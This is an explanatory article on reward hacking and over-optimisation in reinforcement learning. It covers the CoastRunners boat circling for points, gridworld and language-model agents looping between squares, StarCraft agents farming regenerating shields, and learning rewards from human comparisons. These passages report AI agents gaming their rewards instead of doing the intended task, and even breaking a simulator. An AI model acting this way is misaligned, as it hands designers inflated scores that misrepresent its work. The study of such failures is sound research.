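# Reward over-optimisation in games: when a learned or mis-specified reward departs from human intent

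## Rewards, reward models and the designer's intent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward, or a way to learn it from people's judgements, and hopes that a program that collects a lot of it will also do what the designer wants. Reward over-optimisation happens when, under long or powerful training, the reward keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse by the standard that people care about. Many of the documented cases and controlled experiments come from video games.

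### Agent, policy and return

In a racing game, for example, the agent is the program that drives one car, and the environment is everything it acts on, including the track, the physics and the other cars. Several times a second, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and chooses an action, such as how far to turn the wheel. The policy is the rule that determines which action follows each observation. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The designer might give 100 points for crossing the finish line and 20 for picking up a token beside the track.

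Training aims at the total reward over a whole race, which researchers call the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, gives two versions of it. One is the plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. The other is the discounted sum

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, and it makes early reward count for more than late reward. The effect can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 100 points at the finish line are worth about 13 to an agent 200 steps away, and less than one point to an agent 500 steps away. If picking up the token means missing the finish, an agent 200 steps out does better by this arithmetic to take the token. The designer who set $\gamma$ may never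 have meant to say so. (In practice, OpenAI notes, people often aim at the plain sum and discount only inside the estimates that the learning algorithm makes along the way.)

Because games and policies both involve chance, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many races.

### What the designer wants, what training uses, what comes out

Lap time is easy to turn into a reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that the earliest racing agents drove alone and only had to minimise lap time. Once researchers added other cars, reward functions had to account for the rules of motor sport and became complicated. Most people can recognise a driver who wins races and is a good sport, but writing that as a formula is much harder. Reinforcement-learning specialists and game designers spent a long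 period refining the reward for GT Sophy, the Sony agent that outraced top human players of Gran Turismo.

The intended objective in this example is fast and fair racing, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the number that training uses instead, perhaps progress along the track minus a penalty for collisions. The behaviour is what the trained policy does. Analytics India Magazine, summarising a scheme from the AI company DeepMind, calls these the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. Things can go wrong if the blueprint does not match the wishes or the behaviour does not match the blueprint.

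One of the two ways designers get a proxy is to choose it by hand, either by taking the game's own score or by writing a formula. They often add a shaping reward, a small reward for intermediate steps, because an agent that receives nothing before the finish line may never reach it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the agent loses roughly as much reward on leaving a favourable position as it gained by reaching it, so driving in circles gains nothing. Their example of the danger is the boat race CoastRunners, in which an agent rewarded with hand-chosen points circled to hit targets instead of finishing.

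The alternative is to learn the reward. Raters watch pairs of short clips and choose the one that shows better play, and a network called a reward model learns from these preference comparisons to predict reward. This approach is attractive because, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, people often find it easier to judge whether an agent has achieved an outcome than to specify that outcome in full.

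Neither route guarantees a match with the intent. A formula may omit something that the designer took for granted. A reward model may absorb the raters' mistakes, or give wrong values to play unlike any that the raters saw. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the two routes together and measures the error in both by one quantity, the reward gap

$$\Delta(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-R^{*}(s,a),$$

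the proxy reward minus the true reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The shared notation is convenient, but it hides a practical difference. A designer can read a formula line by line, even if its consequences are hard to foresee, and can edit the faulty line. The errors of a reward model lie spread across the weights of a network, where nobody can list them, and the usual correction is to collect more comparisons.

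### Misspecification, hacking and over-optimisation

Researchers use the terms in this field loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, lists over-optimisation, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms for reward hacking or closely related to it. Stricter definitions help when reading experiments.

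Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the intended objective, so it can exist before any training has begun. Wang and colleagues count only differences where the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. By this test, a racing reward in which every number is ten times too big is harmless, but one that ranks a fast lap with three collisions above a slightly slower clean lap is misspecified.

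Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort such errors into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy covers the right considerations in the wrong proportions, as when the penalty for collisions is too small. An ontological error puts a different quantity in place of the one that matters, for instance average speed for finishing time. An error of scope comes from measuring over too small an area, so that a referee who watches only the corners would miss the shoving on the straights. (The racing examples are illustrations; their own main example is road traffic.)

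Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a lot of proxy reward but does badly on the intended objective. In a robot task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that today's large foundation models have not removed this kind of failure and can make it worse.

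It is debatable how badly a policy must perform to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares it with a base policy, such as typical human driving, whereas *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) tests whether any change that improves the proxy return could lower the true return.

A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxies in four simulated settings and trained agents of different sizes on them. The true reward dropped in five of the nine. One of the harmless cases came from Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and shoots enemies. The experimenters rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, then evaluated it on the ordinary game score. The proxy and the score still rose together, because larger networks steered better, survived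 longer and gained points by passing checkpoints. Even here, some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

Over-optimisation means training against a proxy past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the intended objective. It describes a course of training, so a single snapshot of a policy cannot reveal it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, link it to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In their language-model experiments, the score representing the true objective first rose and then fell as optimisation against the learned proxy continued.

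The same pattern appears in games with a hand-written reward. In another Riverraid test, Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as staying alive while moving smoothly, and gave the agent a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement. More training raised both rewards at first, but then raised the proxy at the expense of the true reward. Their summary of the nine proxies seems to list this one as harmless, probably because the summary mainly reflects changes in network size, while the harm appeared when they varied training time. A proxy that seems harmless under one kind of optimisation pressure, such as a larger network, can therefore still cause harm under another, such as longer training.

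Distinguishing hacking from over-optimisation helps the designer decide whether to stop training earlier. Stopping earlier works if the behaviour was good at some earlier point, but not if the policy went straight to the exploit, because then there is no good version to go back to.

### Overfitting, and the wrong goal under the right reward

Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples too closely and does worse on new examples of the same kind. The standard check for overfitting is to test the model on data held back from training. Gao and colleagues, for instance, generated 100,000 comparisons and reserved a tenth of them to test their reward models. A reward model can do well on such a test and still fail when it is used to train a policy. Suppose raters have compared clips of beginners' driving, in which the faster car was nearly always the better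 one. A reward model that simply rewards speed will predict the held-back comparisons well too, because they show the same beginners. As the policy improves, it stops driving like a beginner and finds ways to be fast that no beginner tried. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this change in the situations the policy visits.

The held-back test has some value, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on it are about equally robust to optimisation. But it can't show whether a reward model is accurate on play that nobody has sampled. The Riverraid result with the smoothness penalty shows even more clearly that over-optimisation is distinct from overfitting. People wrote that proxy by hand, so there was no reward model to overfit, yet long training still did harm.

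A policy can also overfit. In a game with little variety, agents tend to memorise a sequence of actions that works on the levels they know, then do badly on new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a failure in which the agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

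The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. Drawing on the same experiment, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect specification, and that a faulty reward and a wrongly learned goal can also occur together. One way to tell the two problems apart is to look at the reward the agent earns when it misbehaves. This reward is high if the agent is hacking its proxy, but the CoinRun agent scored low on the reward it was trained with.

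Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so on their view a designer who always puts the coin at the end has specified the task badly, even if the reward is correct. The narrower usage, which covers only the reward, is more helpful here because changing the reward and changing the levels are different repairs.

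### Why researchers use games, and what a score can show

Most games take few resources to run. An agent can crash a simulated car thousands of times using nothing but computing time, and an experimenter can change one detail, such as the position of a coin, and leave everything else fixed. But a full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, according to Ma and colleagues, who cut the runs to a fifth of that length while they searched for good rewards.

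Games are also useful for studying learned rewards because they have a score. Measuring over-optimisation takes a great many comparisons, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters, and in a game the score can serve the same purpose. A synthetic annotator, a program that prefers whichever clip earned more points, answers the comparisons. The experimenter fits a reward model to the answers, trains a policy on that model without showing the policy the score, and then uses the score to check how well the learned reward did.

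Such an experiment measures agreement with the score, which is only a proxy for what people want from a player. Pan and colleagues cite earlier reports of agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that kept repeating a poor sequence of moves because it earned a small reward each time. A learned reward that reproduced those games' scores perfectly would produce the same loops. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues observe that, for someone using Atari to compare learning algorithms, an agent that exploits a loophole has simply solved the task it was set. But a high score alone can't show whether a reward captures human intent, so a person also has to watch the play.

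## The CoastRunners boat race: a game score that did not reward finishing

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that outscored human players at a boat-racing game without finishing the race. Their short post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, is one of the best-known accounts of reward hacking in a game. The agent's reward was the game's own score, not a reward model trained on human comparisons of gameplay clips, so the case shows what can go wrong with a reward that people choose by hand.

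### The lagoon

OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners and other games through Universe, its software for measuring and training AI agents. (Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI says it used the game through Universe.) Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement-learning systems performed on racing games.

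The assumption is reasonable for a human player, because someone who races along the route will hit targets on the way. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

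The 20 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human players were presumably trying to win races, and OpenAI does not say how many there were or what instructions they had. More importantly, Clark and Amodei say the agent scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. If that is right, a more skilful agent would have circled more precisely rather than gone back to ordinary racing.

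OpenAI also leaves out the number of training runs, the learning algorithm, the length of training and the scores, so a reader can't tell how often training led the agent to the lagoon. It also gives no curve of score against progress in the race. The agent plainly hacked its reward, but we don't know whether it also over-optimised that reward, so we can't tell whether stopping the training early would have helped.

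### Why circling can pay more than racing

An invented example shows how large the pull of a lagoon can be. None of the numbers come from CoastRunners.

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 per step. One boat stays in the lagoon, where it collects 3 points at once and 3 more every 20 steps for ever. Its return is

$$3+3\gamma^{20}+3\gamma^{40}+\cdots=\frac{3}{1-0.99^{20}}\approx 16.5.$$

Another boat races. It passes twelve single targets worth 1 point each, the first at the start and the others at intervals of 20 steps, and it reaches the finish at step 240. Its return from the targets is

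$$1+\gamma^{20}+\cdots+\gamma^{220}=\frac{1-0.99^{240}}{1-0.99^{20}}\approx 5.0.$$

The designer notices the problem and adds a bonus for finishing. The bonus has to make up a gap of about 11.5 points, but it arrives at step 240, when discounting has cut it to about 9 per cent of its value. It must therefore exceed about 128 points for racing to score higher than circling, which is more than ten times all the points on the course. If the designer valued the finish at 50 points, for example, the boat would still circle.

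In this example, changing the discount factor doesn't make a small bonus sufficient, because the bonus needed is never below about 80 points. At 0.999, the bonus keeps most of its value, but the endless loop is worth about 151 points, so the bonus has to exceed about 179 for finishing to be the better choice. At 0.98, the loop is worth only 9 points, but the finish is so heavily discounted that the bonus has to exceed about 770.

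Changing the track works much better. If the lagoon's targets took 92 steps to reappear instead of 20, the loop would be worth slightly less than 5 points, and racing would be worth more than looping even without a bonus.

The order in which an agent discovers rewards also matters. It can score points in the lagoon within moments, but must be able to complete the course before it can receive a finish bonus. A bonus of 130 points would make racing the better policy here, but an agent that had never crossed the line would have no way to learn that.

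### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers add shaping rewards to get around this problem, but people knew well before CoastRunners that these rewards can cause trouble. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

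Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions that leads to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for each step, and the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will always score more than the 100 points at the goal.

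Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. (A state is the whole situation, which in a boat race would include the boat's position and speed and which targets are standing.) The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

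$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Whatever potentials the designer picks, a policy that is best with this reward added is also best without it.

The reason becomes clear on adding up the extra reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. This adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as the best one.

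An episode that runs out of time may stop in a state with a nonzero potential, which leaves an extra term in the sum. This term is usually small. In a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds it by $\gamma^{324}$ times the largest potential, or about 4 per cent of that potential at a discount of 0.99.

In Klassen's row of positions, letting the potential rise by 3 with each position fixes the problem. A step forward still gains 3 points, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip leaves the agent 2 points down for the two steps it took.

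*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that loops can earn some shaping reward. Suppose the potential is minus the number of track sections still to go, and the discount is 0.99. A boat that moves from four sections to go to three earns 1.03 points and loses 0.96 when it moves back, so each round trip brings a small net gain. But shuttling back and forth forever earns a total of 4 points after discounting, the same as driving straight to the finish.

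No potential-based reward can reproduce the game's score, because the targets reappear. With all three targets standing, a boat at the edge of the lagoon can drive a 20-step circle that knocks them over and return as they reappear, or drive a 20-step circle that just misses them. Both circles start and end in the same state, so any potential-based reward would give them the same discounted total, $\gamma^{20}\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)$. The game gives about 3 points for the first circle and none for the second.

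Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. In the invented example, targets that take 92 steps to reappear still break the condition, but racing remains the better of the two policies. When the condition is broken, the designer loses the guarantee and has to examine the particular track.

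If each target awarded points only once, the boat could no longer score by looping endlessly, but this would not restore the guarantee. The boat would keep its points when it crossed the line, so its final score would still depend on how it drove, and it might make a long detour for one more target before finishing.

Krakovna and colleagues present the CoastRunners points as a badly designed shaping reward, but that description fits OpenAI's account only loosely. A shaping reward is added to an underlying reward for the real task, and OpenAI mentions no such reward for finishing the race. If a designer replaced the targets with a correctly designed potential-based reward for progress, they would therefore still need to reward finishing. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, episodes that end in death and episodes that end at the goal earn the same discounted shaping total, and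 only the task reward distinguishes them. A CoastRunners agent trained on potential-based progress alone would likewise have no reason to prefer winning the race to staying at the start.

### The boat race on a small grid

CoastRunners is poorly suited to studying this problem because its score is the only measure of play it provides. The following year, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), most of them at DeepMind, rebuilt the problem in a form that anyone could rerun. They made a set of tiny environments in which an agent moves from square to square. Each environment has a visible reward that the agent trains on and a hidden performance function, which the agent never receives, that measures what the designers actually want.

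The boat race in "AI Safety Gridworlds" takes place on a ring of eight squares around a wall. Four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters one of these squares in the arrow's direction, and it loses 1 point for every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden measure is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so only real laps count.

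A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, earning 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping onto an arrow square and back off takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both earn half a point per step, so the visible reward in the gridworld gives the agent no reason to prefer either, whereas in CoastRunners the exploit scored higher than racing.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure, moving back and forth instead of completing the race. The agents needed a good deal of tuning to maximise even the visible reward, but the researchers did not blame the tuning or the algorithms for the poor performance, since neither algorithm had a way to detect that a reward was wrong.

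The exploit is still easy to find. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a search for it that starts from ten well-behaved boat-race policies. The researchers trained these policies on the hidden score because an agent trained on the visible reward alone discovered the back-and-forth trick by itself, leaving nothing to search for. Their network had fewer than 16,000 adjustable weights.

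Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same race to language models as a grid of text characters. They did not tell the models the goal or the reward rules, and cut the episodes to 50 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two squares, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. It averaged 12.7 on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drove laps and averaged 48.4. It's doubtful that GPT-5-mini was hacking the reward in any strong sense, because it earned much less visible reward than Qwen3, 9.4 points against 24.1. It may have failed to work out what to do.

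Their training experiments are more telling. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. After it, models of every size had settled on the back-and-forth loop. The two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 while their hidden score ended near zero, against about 50 for a model that drives laps. (The 14-billion-parameter run had not fully converged when the budget ran out.)

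Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. They say the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately and therefore never try a whole lap. The small difference in reward may be another reason. If training episodes also lasted 50 steps, neither laps nor loops could earn more than about 25 points, so a model already earning 22 would have gained very little from discovering laps. More exploration helps only if the agent earns enough extra reward from the better behaviour to keep doing it.

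When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, as the designer wanted, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This was real progress around the track, but still less than half the Thinking model's score without the instruction.

### Shields, monsters and animated flowers

Similar problems have occurred in other games when a reward could renew itself or was easy to farm. Dharna and colleagues collect three cases, partly from the recollections of the people involved. In each case, people chose the reward or wrote it by hand.

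The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents passed up chances to destroy Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. This resembles the boat's circling in the CoastRunners lagoon. Shaping theory suggests taking reward away from the agents whenever an enemy's shields recover, so that they gain nothing from the cycle. The team did close the loophole, but the agents then found a way to break the simulator.

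In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that a reward for success alone would teach them nothing, so researchers commonly use the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. During the NetHack Challenge, a competition held in 2021, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. The harm is harder to judge than in CoastRunners, where the boat gave up a race that ordinary players finish. The NetHack agents probably had no realistic chance of bringing back the amulet, so they gave up only progress towards it.

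For the role-playing game Pokemon Red, a researcher named Whidden wrote a reward for novelty. The program stored shrunken screen images and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen looked unlike all of them. Each sight was supposed to earn a reward only once. The agent soon left its starting room, as intended, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

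This reward looked safer than the CoastRunners score because its memory was meant to prevent repeated rewards for the same thing. It failed because the program compared images, and an animated flower's appearance kept changing. To rule out farming, a designer has to check whether the thing being counted can recur and whether the program will recognise it when it does.

### The case for the agent

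The simplest defence of the CoastRunners agent is that it played for points and got them. Krakovna and colleagues accept this defence for work whose purpose is to test learning algorithms. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, an entry for CoastRunners in a public catalogue of AI failures, points the same way when it classes the case as a failure of specification. (The entry also carries a machine-generated label, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals", which is misleading. The agent pursued the score that OpenAI had given it.)

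The defence holds for the algorithm but not for the benchmark. OpenAI wanted to know how well its systems performed on racing games. Anyone who saw only the agent's score, which was 20 per cent above that of human players, would have concluded that it raced very well, when it had not learned to finish the race. A loophole therefore matters even to someone who only wants to compare algorithms, if the score is supposed to measure a particular skill.

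Leike and colleagues consider a related complaint about their gridworlds, that it is unfair to judge an agent by a measure it cannot see. They ask how an agent could know that stepping back and forth on one tile is a worse way to earn reward than driving round the track, and concede that the task seems impossible when put that way. They answer that designers will go on making mistakes in reward functions, so people need agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They add that these mistakes differ from an agent's ordinary weaknesses. An agent that performs badly when its surroundings change loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

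The complaint seems right about blame, but it does not solve the practical problem. The CoastRunners agent could not have learned that finishing mattered unless someone supplied that information, through a better reward or in some other way.

Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle for ever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without considering its environment. They did not test this on the game, but the invented example supports them, since making three targets reappear more slowly was enough to change which behaviour scored highest. OpenAI's own explanation also mentions the layout.

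A better track layout would have hidden the fault more than fixed it. On a track without a lagoon, the score would still have given no points for finishing, and a boat that hit every target and stopped just short of the line would have lost no points. OpenAI designed neither the game's scoring nor its track, but it chose to use the score as a reward, and to judge that choice it needed to look at the scoring and the track together. A designer can do some of this before training by checking where on the track a boat can earn points twice.

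### OpenAI's proposed remedies

Clark and Amodei name three lines of research that might help, besides designing reward functions more carefully. One is learning from demonstrations, in which the agent imitates human play, so the designer does not have to specify a reward directly. Since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course, the agent would try to finish it too.

Another possible remedy is human feedback, used instead of demonstrations or alongside them. People could judge the quality of whole episodes, or share control with the agent as it plays. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped this agent from going round in circles, but this was a guess, as they reported no trial of it on CoastRunners. Researchers have since trained an agent from human feedback in another racing game, Enduro, and tested feedback-based remedies for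 reward hacking.

Clark and Amodei's remaining suggestion is transfer learning, in which a system trains on many similar games and infers a "common sense" reward for a new one. Most racing games are about finishing, so a system trained on many of them might prioritise finishing in CoastRunners, regardless of how the game was scored. They thought this was closer to how a person approaches an unfamiliar game.

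They also expected the remedies to have faults, and gave examples from transfer learning. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may have adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to give badly wrong answers. The inferred reward could then be high in strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal. A reward model fitted to human judgements could have the same problem.

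## How a reward is learned from comparisons of play

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them any score. The agents learned instead from comparisons in which people chose the behaviour they preferred.

An agent learning an Atari game may need thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could watch and reward directly. The researchers therefore collected judgements on less than 1 per cent of the play and used them to train a reward model that supplied a reward at every step. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier system, TAMER, that learned a reward model from people's scores for an agent's actions, but treats the 2017 study as the primary reference for later work.

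### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy plays the game, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise predicted reward. In the second, a program takes pairs of clips from this play and sends them to a rater to compare. In the third, training adjusts the reward model to fit the raters' answers, and the policy then receives rewards from the updated model. All three continue throughout training, so the raters keep seeing what the current policy does.

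For Atari, the reward model takes four consecutive frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a single number, the predicted reward for that moment. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the network could not read the reward from it. They also hid the ends of games from the agent, so that play appeared continuous, because a game that stops when the player dies reveals that dying is bad.

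Contractors played each game for five minutes, then compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps (1.7 seconds) long. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got there, for instance how many lives it had left. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

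The researchers tried to use the shortest clips that didn't waste the raters' time. Raters needed a moment to understand any clip, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to its length. In the robot tasks, the researchers also tried single frames, but these would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

The raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from a policy that acted at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell during training, halving by the time the agent had played 5 million frames. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on and left some comparisons for the new situations it reached later. To keep up with those situations, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that agents could behave bizarrely if all the comparisons came from the start of training.

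### From choices to rewards

A rater says only which clip is better, but the policy needs a number for every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects the two. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and $R_B$ the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

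Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. The formula gives $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, so the model predicts that the rater will choose A 73 per cent of the time.

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer that the rater chose:

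$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\bigl[\mu_A\ln P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\ln P(B\succ A)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater picks A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. If the rater picks B, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training on an unexpected choice of B therefore raises the predicted rewards in clip B and lowers those in clip A. The rater never says which of the 25 steps decided the choice, so the network has to learn this from what the preferred clips have in common.

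People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. This changes the prediction in the example from 73 per cent to $0.9\times0.73+0.05$, or about 71 per cent. The adjustment matters more when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. If the totals differ by 10 points and the rater picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but about 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake can do much less damage to the reward model.

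Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted preference doesn't change. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that paired comparisons can identify only differences in reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of methods for language models that use the same formula. An added constant could change which policy is best in a game that ends, because an agent that earns extra reward at every step has a reason to prolong the game. It doesn't change the best policy in an endless game, where every policy receives the same extra amount.

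Doubling every reward would change the 73 per cent prediction to 88 per cent, so the comparisons carry some information about the size of the rewards, but they mainly reflect how consistently raters choose. An event that raters always prefer, but only slightly, can end up with a bigger reward than one that matters a lot but divides them. Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to have an average of zero and, in Atari, a standard deviation of 0.05. This lets the learning algorithm use settings that already work for real game scores, but it doesn't correct the relative sizes of the rewards.

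They also trained an ensemble of three reward models instead of a single model. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, with some held back to check for overfitting, and the policy received the average of their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs of clips to show the raters, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and sent those on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues called this method crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Researchers also use ensembles as a safeguard against over-optimisation.

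### The first Atari results

The 2017 study covered seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. The researchers also ran the method with a synthetic annotator and trained ordinary agents directly on the game's score.

With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the agents matched or came close to the ordinary agents in BeamRider and Pong. They reached a similar level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched the ordinary agents. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. But each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic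 comparisons may be due to chance.

The method also worked for behaviour that had no score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright each time.

### Adding demonstrations

In the original method, raters can judge only what the agent does, and an agent that explores badly shows them little worth judging. To address this, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, began with demonstrations by an expert game tester, who recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The policy first learned to imitate the tester, then improved through comparisons.

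They also changed the learning algorithm. The 2017 Atari agent adjusted the probabilities of its actions directly, whereas the new agent was value-based, meaning it estimated the return from each action and usually took the action with the highest estimate. It learned repeatedly from a store of past play. Each time training drew a moment from the store, the current reward model recalculated the reward for that moment, so improvements in the reward model applied to old play too.

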